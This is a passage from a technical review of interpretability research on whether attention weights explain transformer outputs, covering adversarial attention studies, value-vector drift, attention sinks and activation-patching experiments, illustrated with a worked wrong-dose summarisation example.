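Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The table gives the main results for four of the datasets. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Diabetes and Anemia use hospital discharge summaries, and SST and IMDb use film reviews.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
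|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM, trained adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
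| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an LSTM with equal attention on every word instead of learned attention. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Because learned attention hardly helps on such tasks, they argue that these tasks are poor tests of whether attention explains anything. They dropped both datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

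One test compared the attention weights of eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot on texts labeled negative for diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less remarkable. The test shows how much variation is normal, but it also raises a problem for using attention as an explanation. If equally accurate models distribute their attention differently, an attention map from one of them is weak evidence of what the task requires.

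One test gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that processes each word without its context. On all four datasets, weights taken from an LSTM worked better than uniform weights and better than those the simple model learned for itself. The LSTM's attention had therefore picked out words that were also useful to a different model. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, though it doesn't establish how much the LSTM itself relied on those words.

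**A trained adversary.** Finally, they trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. Its loss for each text was:

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a‖α_b)

where a is the adversary, b is the original model, and a larger λ rewards greater differences in attention. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, this is much harder than searching text by text, and the results were less extreme. Such adversaries do exist, however. With an average divergence of at least 0.4, the best ones scored 0.775 on Diabetes, 0.942 on Anemia, 0.823 on SST and 0.906 on IMDb, about the same as the originals. On SST, raising the divergence from 0.075 to 0.623 increased the average change in prediction only from 0.032 to 0.038.

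The adversaries in the table come from a setting with more divergent attention, and their weights usually worked poorly in the simple model. On IMDb, the adversary scored 0.905, but the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, compared with 0.863 with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that normal training teaches attention something meaningful. The result also supports Jain and Wallace, because the adversary classifies reviews as well as the original while attending to words that are much less useful on their own. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that an attention map is informative.

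The result on the Anemia dataset, where the task is to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia, goes against Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument. The simple model did slightly better with the adversary's weights (0.932) than with the original weights (0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the large share of positive cases and to a few telling words that an adversary can hardly avoid, which kept its attention closer to the original. But the average divergence between the two sets of weights was still 0.576, or 83 per cent of the maximum, compared with 0.615 on IMDb. Two very different sets of weights were about equally useful, so the test can't show which better describes how the original model reached its predictions.

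### When either of two sentences is enough

A report that gives the same dose twice is a hard case for both sides. Suppose the drug list contains "The current dose is 5 mg" and the treatment plan contains "Continue 5 mg daily". Either sentence is enough for a correct summary. One head puts 0.8 of its attention on the list, 0.1 on the plan and 0.1 on irrelevant text. Either dose sentence would add 1 to the answer margin if it received all of the head's attention. The rest of the model subtracts 0.2 because 50 mg was the usual dose in the training text. When a sentence is missing, the head divides its attention among the remaining text in the same proportions.

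| Change | List | Plan | Other text | Answer margin | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 5 mg |
| Swap the weights of list and plan | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 5 mg |
| Delete the list sentence | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 5 mg |
| Delete the plan sentence | 0.889 | – | 0.111 | 0.689 | 5 mg |
| Delete both | – | – | 1.000 | −0.200 | 50 mg |

Swapping the weights gives a divergence of 0.310 nats, 45 per cent of the maximum, and leaves the margin unchanged. By Jain and Wallace's standard, this counts against the original map. But in the original run, the list supplied 0.8 of the 0.9 that the head added, so the map describes that run accurately. As Wiegreffe and Pinter argue, an alternative map with the same output doesn't make the original false.

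Their position also has a weakness here. Someone who learned that the model relied on the list would wrongly expect the dose to change without it, because the attention map shows only one of the two sufficient reasons. Jain and Wallace anticipate this and maintain that a model with several plausible reasons should highlight all of them.

A trained adversary wouldn't settle whether attention explains the output. A second model that always attends to the plan would make the same predictions as the first on reports that state the same dose in both places, but for a different reason. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Wiegreffe and Pinter's approach relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jain and Wallace's approach relies on a related assumption about one model, that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning.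 Both assumptions can fail when the input contains duplicate evidence. Changing the dose in one of the sentences would help tell the two models apart, because their answers could then differ.

Duplicates are also a problem for counterfactual tests in general. Mueller uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so removing one rock at a time would suggest that neither caused the break. Likewise, neither deletion in the table changes the dose alone, but the two together do.

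Removing sentences in combination solves this in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A report with 20 sentences has 190 pairs and more than a million possible subsets. Mueller suggests searching step by step instead of exhaustively, and adding causes as well as removing them. In the dose example, a researcher could insert the list sentence into a report that has neither statement and see whether the model then gives 5 mg. This test can detect a sufficient cause that deletion misses.

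The answer margin is also more informative than the printed dose, since deleting the list sentence lowers the margin by 0.4. But deleting the plan sentence lowers it by only 0.011, which greatly understates the effect that sentence could have alone. Mueller notes that several causes in a network usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated duplicate causes acting strictly at the same time in large language models. Researchers had, however, found backup heads, which take over when another head stops working.

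Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, may have encountered the same problem in text classifiers. They set the highest attention weight in each text to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, then separately did the same for a randomly chosen weight. In 84 to 90 per cent of texts across four datasets, neither removal changed the predicted class, even though these models typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that a question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify its topic.

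Serrano and Smith removed attention weights cumulatively in ranked order, highest first, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half the texts. In all 16, the texts where gradients needed fewer outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Attention can therefore serve as a warning sign, but it is not enough to identify the cause of a particular output.

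### Later assessments

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why different weights so often give the same prediction. In these classifiers, the final score (before its conversion to a probability) is a weighted average:

score = Σ_t α_t · s_t

Here α_t is the attention weight on word t, and s_t is the score the classifier would give if all its attention went to that word. If every s_t is the same, the weights make no difference. This was nearly true of some of their models. On news articles, single hidden states gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887, so attending to almost any word would have given the same label.

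Tutek and Šnajder then trained models with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to its own word. The average probability fell to 0.615, and shuffling the weights now lowered F1 by 14.6 points instead of 3.9. With unshuffled weights, the new model scored almost as well as the old one (95.0 against 95.9). Weights are a better basis for an explanation when shuffling them hurts performance, although Tutek and Šnajder warn that their method is far from foolproof.

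Their results also qualify the test with uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a model with uniform attention from the start and lost 2.3 points of F1 on IMDb. Tutek and Šnajder gave uniform attention to a model that had already learned its own weights and lost 10.0 points. The models differed slightly, but the tests also measure different things. Training with uniform attention shows whether the task needs learned weights, while replacing the weights after training shows whether a particular model uses them. An explanation of the wrong dose depends on what the clinician's model uses, even if another model could do without it.

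Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone would use attention for this purpose at all. If a developer wants to know which input words mattered most, saliency methods address that question directly. A simple one multiplies the gradient of the output by the input:

saliency of word i = ∇_(x_i) f · x_i

Here x_i is the vector for word i and f is the model's score for the output. The gradient accounts for every step from the input to that score, whereas an attention weight describes one step, often after information from different words has mixed. For the dose, f could be the answer margin, and a single backward pass would give a value for every token in the report.

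Saliency methods have problems too. Bastings and Filippova note that some are unreliable, and that deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd rather than because the word mattered. They also doubt that any list of word scores can fully explain a deep network. They cite evidence that text classification may have been the wrong test of attention, since making attention weights uniform hurts performance much more in translation, where the model has to connect two texts.

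Attention weights also lack a sign. A high weight on "50" could mean that the head raises the score of "50", or that it recognises the old dose and lowers it. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the highest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident. Instead, it became more confident, meaning the input had counted against the prediction, in 28 per cent of cases for news articles, 31 per cent for Yelp reviews and 40 per cent for questions about images. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, the explanation had the wrong sign in only 2 to 6 per cent of cases. In a separate experiment with review classifiers, adding layers generally made these sign errors more frequent, which suggests that attention maps from models with dozens of layers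 may be less reliable.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) report the most favourable of these later results in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They grouped hidden states by attention rank and measured how much information each group carried about the model's output. With an LSTM and additive attention, the type used in most of the 2019 experiments, higher-ranked groups consistently tended to carry more information, except when the weights were nearly equal. The results are averages over a whole dataset, and they concern hidden states rather than the words themselves. A hidden state can carry information about an output without having caused it, so the finding supports attention as a predictor more than as an explanation of any single output.

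Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and task, or for a particular group of similar inputs, rather than seeking a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find a case where it fails. Under their approach, a hospital could ask whether attention maps are reliable for doses in discharge summaries, regardless of how well they work on film reviews.

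The 2019 results don't settle that question, because the classifiers tested differ from a modern text generator in ways that could make attention's effect on the output stronger or weaker. They had only one or two attention layers, the last one close to the output, and most chose between a handful of labels. A language model has many heads in many layers and chooses from tens of thousands of tokens. Only experiments that alter attention inside such models can show how much a given head contributes. Serrano and Smith warn that their measure wouldn't transfer well, since with so many possible outputs almost any disturbance might change the choice. A summary could also switch from "5 mg" to "five milligrams" without introducing an error, so it is better to track the margin between the two doses than to wait for the wording to change.

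## Value representations: what the attended tokens carry

A typing error can also change the value vectors, so the margin between the two doses can fall even when every attention weight stays the same. Li and colleagues treat this value drift as a second source of error alongside attention reallocation, and give a formula that separates the two.

### Splitting the change in two

Take one head at the position where the model chooses the dose. In the clean run it gives weight a_j to token j, whose value vector is v_j. In the run with the typing error these become a′_j and v′_j. Adding and subtracting Σ a′_j v_j splits the change in the head's output into two sums:

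Σ a′_j v′_j − Σ a_j v_j = Σ (a′_j − a_j) v_j + Σ a′_j (v′_j − v_j)

The first sum on the right is the effect of reallocation, the change in each weight times the old value. The second is value drift, the change in each value times the new weight. The equation is exact for single tokens, as long as every token in one run has a counterpart in the other.

To avoid pairing tokens, Li and colleagues work with segments. They replace the weights with the attention mass on each segment and the value vectors with the segment's average. Their reallocation measure compares the same attention masses. The equation becomes approximate because attention can also move within a segment. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to the sentence with the current dose, split evenly between "5" and "mg". At full weight, "5" would add 6 to the answer margin and "mg" would add 2, so the sentence adds 0.25 · 6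 + 0.25 · 2 = 2. If the split changes to 0.1 and 0.4, the sentence adds only 1.4. Its attention mass is still 0.5 and its average value is still 4, so both terms of the segment formula are 0 even though the sentence's contribution fell by 0.6.

Weighting the average by attention makes the total correct but attributes the loss to the wrong cause. The sentence's average falls from 4 to 2.8, so the formula counts 0.5 · (−1.2) = −0.6 as value drift, although no value vector has changed. When the sentence contains a dose, it is safer to treat the number as its own segment.

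The formula also involves a choice about interaction. When a token's weight and value both change, part of the effect comes from the combination:

Σ (a′_j − a_j)(v′_j − v_j)

Li and colleagues count this part as value drift because they multiply the change in values by the new weights. Multiplying by the old weights instead would count it as reallocation. Both versions give the same total, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer one.

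### The split applied to the dose

Suppose the head attends to the sentence with the current dose, the sentence with the old dose, and a start token. The last two columns show how much each would add to the answer margin if it received all of the head's attention.

| Source | Weight, clean | Weight, with error | Contribution at full weight, clean | Contribution at full weight, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
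| Current dose | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| Old dose | 0.2 | 0.4 | −2 | −2 |
| Start token | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The head's share of the margin falls by 1.8:

clean: 0.5 · 4 + 0.2 · (−2) + 0.3 · 0 = 1.6

with error: 0.3 · 2 + 0.4 · (−2) + 0.3 · 0 = −0.2

Li and colleagues' split attributes −1.2 of this to reallocation (−0.2 · 4 + 0.2 · (−2)) and −0.6 to value drift (0.3 · (2 − 4)), so attention accounts for two thirds of the fall. If the interaction is counted under reallocation instead of value drift, reallocation contributes −0.8 and value drift −1.0, and attention's share drops to 44 per cent. Averaging the two splits gives the Shapley value from game theory, which is −1.0 for reallocation and −0.8 for value drift.

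Looking at all four combinations of weights and values is more informative. The table shows the margin for each, assuming the rest of the model adds nothing to it.

| | Clean values | Values with error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Weights with error | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Restoring only the clean attention weights in the failing run recovers 0.8, and restoring only the clean values recovers 0.6. The remaining 0.4 returns only when both are restored. Either repair alone brings the margin above zero, so the summary gives 5 mg again. A researcher who tried only one repair might therefore blame the error on whichever component they restored. But putting either the bad weights or the bad values alone into the clean run doesn't produce 50 mg, so the error needed both.

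A run that combines one run's attention pattern with another's values can give an answer that neither original run gave. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) tests this in models that pass a text through the same layers several times. In one design, the first run has to follow a link from C to D. The second has to follow a link from A to B, but its text also contains a link from C to E. Copying only an attention head's pattern from the first run into the second should make the model select the link from C and answer E. Copying the head's whole output should instead bring over D. The paper concludes that the pattern can influence which content the head selects, while the values still come from the run it is copied into.

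In a decoder-only model, the order of the prompt determines whether the values can change, because no token can affect an earlier position. If the clinician's request comes after the report, the value vectors at "5" and "50" are each the same in both runs, and value drift within the report is 0. The fall from 4 to 2 in the example therefore requires either a request that comes before the report or an encoder-decoder model whose encoder processes both together.

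### Large shifts without errors, and errors without shifts

Reallocation can be large and harmless, as in the report that stated the same dose in two sentences. When those sentences swapped attention weights, the gain on one cancelled the loss on the other, so both terms of the split were 0 even though r_u was large.

In the opposite case, the weights stay at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but the contribution of the current dose goes from 4 to −1. r_u is 0, yet the margin falls from 1.6 to −0.9 and the summary gives 50 mg. This is possible because the model computes keys and values with different matrices, so a change in the vector at "5" can alter its value vector without affecting how well its key matches the query.

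### Attention sinks and the size of value vectors

The start token in the example receives 0.3 of the attention and adds nothing to the margin. Attention sinks in real models often come close to this. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed a measure that takes the value vector into account:

‖a_j · f(x_j)‖

Here f(x_j) is the value vector at token j after the head's output matrix has mapped it to the model's full dimension, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length (its norm). A token with a large attention weight still scores low if its vector is very short.

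They applied the measure to BERT, a model that processes text in both directions, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Punctuation marks and the special markers that open and separate passages received large weights but contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the norm of f(x) was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The result supports an older idea that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information for it to collect.

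BERT also gave common words less influence through their vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06), so an attention map would not show this effect.

*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that the sink at the first position of a decoder-only model forms within two transformer blocks even without a start marker, so it depends on the position more than on a particular token. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value vector there is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows why attending to such a token does so little. The norm of a head's output o cannot exceed the weighted sum of the norms of its values:

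‖o‖ ≤ Σ a_j ‖v_j‖

If an attention sink whose value vector has norm 0.1 receives 0.8 of the attention weight, and tokens whose value vectors have norm 1 share the rest, the norm of the head's output is at most 0.28. The head then changes the residual stream very little.

A sink can still affect the answer by taking weight from other tokens. Suppose the typing error raises the start token's weight from 0.3 to 0.65 and halves the weights on both doses, while all the values stay the same. The head's contribution to the margin falls from 1.6 to 0.8. It still favours 5 mg, although r_u is about 0.063, twice as high as in the main example. If the rest of the model favours 50 mg by 1, this drop changes the summary from 5 mg to 50 mg.

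Some sinks also have long value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions. Even a short value vector may be useful. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of models that handle several media, finds that the sink's value acts as a shared bias because most tokens attend to it strongly. Suppressing attention to the sinks did not improve performance.

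This shared bias mostly cancels when comparing two runs. In a decoder-only model, the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its value vector is the same in both runs if both prompts start with the same token. It can then contribute to the difference between the runs only through a change in its attention weight.

### From size to direction

Like an attention weight, a value vector's norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers the margin. In the clean run of the dose example, the old dose contributes −0.4 to the margin, which counts against 5 mg, but this can't be seen from the norm. A value vector with a large norm might also be unrelated to either dose.

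Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure the direction as well. Their method, LOCOS, calculates how much a head's output from position j adds to the vocabulary score of the correct answer y:

φ_j = a_j · (u_y · W_O v_j)

W_O is the head's output matrix, and u_y is the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to y. In their illustration, a passage mentions the Eiffel Tower and the answer to a question about it is "Yuki". One head gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki", while another gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3. A method based on attention weights would wrongly pick the first head, although the second contributes more to the answer.

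Some heads favour an answer whatever the passage contains. LOCOS therefore compares the sentence that holds the answer, known as the needle, with the rest of the text:

head score = Σ_(j in needle) φ_j − n / (N − n) · Σ_(j elsewhere) φ_j

N is the number of positions and n is the number in the needle, so the fraction scales the rest of the text down to the needle's length. LOCOS averages this over all correct answer tokens.

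Gema and colleagues tested the ranking by disabling the highest-scoring heads and measuring performance on 800 held-out questions from NoLiMa, a benchmark whose answers require more than copying a word. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the top 50 heads from an older method, which looks for heads that attend to the token the model then outputs, lowered the score to 0.292. Simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training stayed close to normal.

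Part of this advantage came from the comparison with the rest of the text rather than from the values. When Gema and colleagues kept that comparison but used attention weights alone, disabling 50 heads of Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148, about halfway between the results for the older method and LOCOS. LOCOS also did better than attention alone on Qwen3-32B (0.077 against 0.346), and they performed about equally on two other models. On Gemma-3-27B, attention alone found the more important heads, with ROUGE-L at 0.118 after disabling 20, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. Adding the values made the method more reliable across models but didn't improve it on every one.

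The experiment disabled the heads by replacing each head's query with an average one, which changes where the head attends but leaves the value vectors alone. It therefore shows that these heads need the right attention weights to retrieve an answer. The value vectors helped to find the heads.

In the wrong-dose example, the score of "50" may rise along with the score of "5", so the score of "5" alone is not enough. Replacing u_y with the difference between the rows for "5" and "50" gives each token's direct contribution to the answer margin. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) score whole heads this way in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, using two answer words. They caution that the scores need not add up to the effect of an intervention, because later layers and the final normalisation also change in response to it. Gema and colleagues found a similar problem when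 they compared their ranking with one from patching. The two top-ten lists shared only two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. A LOCOS score is therefore better for choosing a group of heads to investigate than for ranking individual heads.

### Weights and values when sources conflict

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, replaced weights and values separately in models given two conflicting sources. Their benchmark, SourceClash, contains 1,271 sets of prompts from ten fields, including cooking, law and medicine. Each set has a task, a rule to follow and a retrieved text. In one set, the rule requires strictly vegan pastry, but the retrieved tiramisu recipe uses three eggs and mascarpone. In other versions of the set, the retrieved text agrees with the rule. An answer counts as valid if it contains the required phrases and no forbidden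 ones.

| Condition | Valid answers, average of nine models |
|---|---|
| Retrieved text conflicts with the rule | 25.7% |
| Retrieved text restates the rule | 78.2% |
| Retrieved text agrees and adds a detail | 72.8% |
| Rule without a retrieved text | 32.7% |
| Unrelated retrieved text without the rule | 1.4% |

Compared with the rule alone, conflicting text lowered the rate by 7 points, while agreeing text, which restated the rule, raised it by 45.5 points. Most of the difference between agreeing and conflicting runs therefore comes from the increase with agreeing text. Patching from an agreeing run into a conflicting one can bring in the right answer as well as remove the influence of the wrong one.

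Jiang and colleagues examined the internals of four models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. They measured an answer margin, the log-probability of the valid answers minus that of the invalid ones. The gap in margin between the agreeing and conflicting runs usually peaked soon after the model started writing, on average at step 3.0 to 4.4. In fewer than 6 per cent of cases, it peaked while the model was still processing the prompt. For each example, they measured all their patches at an early step where the gap was at least 70 per cent of its maximum and after which it kept the same sign.

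By that step, the two runs may already have produced different words, which could have caused the gap. To control for this, Jiang and colleagues gave both prompts the same opening words, first from the agreeing run and then from the conflicting run, and averaged the two gaps. A gap of 2.34 to 3.27 remained, or 67 to 76 per cent of the original. The control used Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but only the first two were also in the patching experiments.

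First, they patched the residual stream at the chosen step by copying it from the agreeing run into the conflicting one. In Gemma-3-12B, this raised the margin by 4.963. Patching the positions of the retrieved text raised it by only 0.465, and patching those of the rule barely raised it. The last result is expected, because the rule comes first in the prompt and later text can't affect it.

They then patched only attention's contribution to that step, taking both the weights and the values, only the values, or only the weights from the agreeing run. Each percentage is the share of the full effect that the partial patch recovered.

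| Model | Full effect, whole prompt | Values only | Weights only | Full effect, retrieved text | Values only | Weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 68.3% | 15.1% | 0.460 | 55.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 67.7% | 12.2% | 1.247 | 52.4% | 17.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 64.8% | 12.1% | 0.443 | 70.4% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 82.6% | 8.5% | 0.339 | 84.7% | 26.3% |

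Patching the values over the whole prompt recovered 64.8 to 82.6 per cent of the effect, and patching the weights recovered 8.5 to 15.1 per cent. In the dose example, the same measure gives 33 per cent for values and 44 per cent for weights. The two percentages need not add up to 100. Over the whole prompt they total 77 to 91 per cent, because some of the effect needs both patches. For the retrieved text in Qwen3-14B they total 111 per cent, so the two patches overlap there.

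The design somewhat favours values. The agreeing and conflicting texts contain different words, so their value vectors are bound to differ, whereas a typing error in the clinician's request leaves the report unchanged. Combining weights from one text with values from another also requires pairing their tokens. Jiang and colleagues describe how they found the boundaries of each source but not how they paired tokens within it. If the pairing is poor, a weight computed for one word is applied to the value of another.

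Further tests suggest that the values carried more than the forbidden word. Using matched examples, Jiang and colleagues identified directions in the attention output that distinguish one retrieved cue from another, and directions that distinguish wording that permits a cue from wording that rules it out. Removing the cue directions raised the margin by 0.291 to 0.626, and removing the permission directions raised it by 0.220 to 0.436. In a patient's report, the value vector at "50" might similarly carry both the number and the information that it is an old dose, and losing the latter could be enough to cause an error.

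Jiang and colleagues also let two models finish their answers after an intervention at the attention output. On 219 held-out conflicts, Llama-3-8B went from 38 valid answers to 51, a gain of 5.94 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.37 to 10.50). Qwen3-14B went from 56 to 68, a gain of 5.48 points (0.91 to 10.05). Patches of the same size from unrelated examples had almost no effect. When text restated the rule, the same models gave valid answers in about 72 and 83 per cent of these cases, so the intervention achieved roughly a tenth of the gain from restating the rule.

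### Values that earlier attention built

Attention helps produce the value vectors, which is the main objection to reading these results as "values, not attention." In the first layer, a value vector depends only on its own token. In every later layer, the model computes it from a residual stream that already includes information earlier heads added from other positions. A patch that copies values in a late layer therefore also copies whatever earlier attention contributed to them.

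Another of Jiang and colleagues' experiments supports this objection. They looked for directions in the value contributions that distinguish conflicting from agreeing runs, and removed them from new conflicts. Removing directions from the retrieved text raised the margin by 0.11 to 0.22, compared with 0.63 to 0.95 for directions from the rest of the prompt. The rest of the prompt has the same wording in both runs, and feed-forward blocks process each position separately, so only attention in earlier layers can have carried the difference there. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the retrieved text accounts for part of the signal.

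Suppose that, in the dose example, an earlier head helps mark "5" as the current dose by attending from "5" back to the word "current" in the request. The current dose's contribution in the later layer is 8 times this earlier attention weight, so when the typing error lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.25, the contribution falls from 4 to 2. Restoring the clean weights in both layers returns the margin to 1.6 without patching any values. A researcher who patched only the later layer would find that clean weights recover 0.8 and clean values another 0.6, and would attribute much of the drop to value drift.

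Both descriptions of the later layer are correct. But a claim that values matter more than weights holds only for the layers and step that the researcher patched. Attention may still have played a large part in the error as a whole.

### Two smaller patching studies

The objection is much weaker in the lowest layers, where little attention has taken place. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split ordinary words to study how Llama-2-7B recombines words that are split into several tokens, as "currnet" probably would be. The model recovered "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or".

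They then copied the attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, and checked whether the model's internal representation came to resemble "poor". In the second layer (Layer 1, counting from 0), this closed 53 per cent of the gap on average across 6,409 such pairs. Three heads together closed 39 per cent. Almost all the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece of the word. Patching queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect.

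Only one layer of attention precedes these values, and at the first piece it can attend only to the start marker and the piece itself. The values must therefore carry mainly the identity of that piece. The result depends on the choice of pairs, which differed only in their first piece. When Busigin and Pinter used pairs with the same first piece and different second pieces, patching the attention output closed just 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the feed-forward block closed 53 per cent. A misspelling could change either the first piece or the second, depending on where it splits the word.

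In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30. Raising one neuron's activation just before the model answered changed its choice from 17 to 15. Both numbers start with 1, and the edit ended before the model processed that digit. The edit could therefore affect the second digit only through the keys and values stored for the edited position.

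Swapping both keys and values between the edited and unedited runs in two neighbouring layers moved the margin between 7 and 5 by about 68 per cent of the difference between the runs. Swapping values alone moved it by about 54 per cent and keys alone by about 14 per cent. These add up to the joint effect, so there was almost no interaction. Values accounted for slightly less than 80 per cent of the joint effect, the threshold Huang and Liu had set in advance for calling them dominant.

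The case is also unusual, because Huang and Liu chose the prompt for having the only one of 199 measured conditions in which an edit changed the most probable answer. The margin between 17 and 15 was 0.39 nats on this prompt, compared with a median of 19.8 across all 18 prompts. On another prompt, where the margin was large, the edit had a similar kind of influence but the answer stayed at 17. Huang and Liu add that exchanging keys and values doesn't cleanly separate where the model attends from what it retrieves, because either exchange can change the queries in later layers.

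### When the weights matter more

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. They extracted the combined output of the attention heads that represent the task, added it to a prompt without examples, and used the resulting accuracy to measure how well the output represented the task. The output worked better when the examples in the original prompt could attend to one another than when the researchers blocked this. Attention weights were a more consistent factor in this difference than value representations.

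The experiment tested all four combinations of weights and values from the two versions, as in the table for the dose. Across tasks, the queries and keys, which determine the weights, produced the most consistent gains, while the effect of the values varied more. The pattern was clearest when two thirds of the examples fitted more than one task. When the examples could attend to one another, the heads concentrated more on those that identified the task.

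Earlier attention also contributed to this result. The keys differed between the versions depending on whether lower layers had passed information from one example to another. The effect of the attention weights in one layer can therefore depend on what attention did in earlier layers, just as the effect of the values can.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces how an earlier attention layer affects the answer through the attention patterns of later heads. The experiments copy that layer's output from one run into another and record how the patterns change in later heads that are important for the answer. Inserting only the changed patterns into an untouched run reproduced a substantial part of the copied output's effect on the answer. Holding the patterns fixed while copying the output removed a substantial part of that effect.

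In the dose example, the order of the prompt limits which of these results can apply. If the clinician's request follows the report in a decoder-only model, patching the values at "5" and "50" has no effect because those values are the same in both runs. The error must come from changed attention weights on the report, from what the request and later tokens carry, or from processing outside attention. If the request comes first, the values in the report can also change, and testing only the attention weights could miss part of the error.

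## Decoder dynamics: what happens between attention and the finished text

Li and colleagues list decoder dynamics as one of the things besides attention that shape a model's output. The term covers everything that happens between an attention map and the finished text. Within one step, other heads, feed-forward blocks and later layers add to, transform or cancel a head's output. The model then uses its vocabulary scores to choose a single token, which becomes input and affects attention at every later step. In the dose example, the processing within a step or the choice of token can produce "50" even when the attention map looks ordinary, and feedback from the written text can produce a striking map after the model has made the mistake.

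### Tracing contributions to the scores

ALTI-Logit, a method that Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues presented in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), traces the score of a possible next token back to the tokens in the prompt. It first calculates how much the vector at each position adds to the score in each attention layer. By the later layers, each vector mixes information from several tokens, so the method divides the vector's contribution among those tokens according to their estimated shares of the mixture. In the paper's illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the score of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it contributes 10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6.

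Tracing the difference between two candidate words' scores back to the prompt shows why the model preferred one of them. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small scores "has" 3.1 higher than "have", and ALTI-Logit traces the preference to "report", the subject of the sentence. The same calculation for "5" and "50" would show how much each word in the clinician's prompt contributed to the difference between their scores.

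Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. It ranked that word higher than gradients or word deletion did. Agreement with grammar makes an explanation plausible, but the models could have relied on something else, and the researchers didn't intervene on them to check. Attention weights and contributions to the scores can also diverge widely. When the researchers used each to match German words to their English translations, the weights from the best layer of a multilingual model had an error rate of 96.4 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for the contributions.

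Ferrando and colleagues also found that a few of the patterns stored in feed-forward blocks consistently favoured the grammatical word. One raised the scores of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that", and another favoured plural nouns after "these" or "those", but an attention map would show neither effect.

### Same attention, different answer

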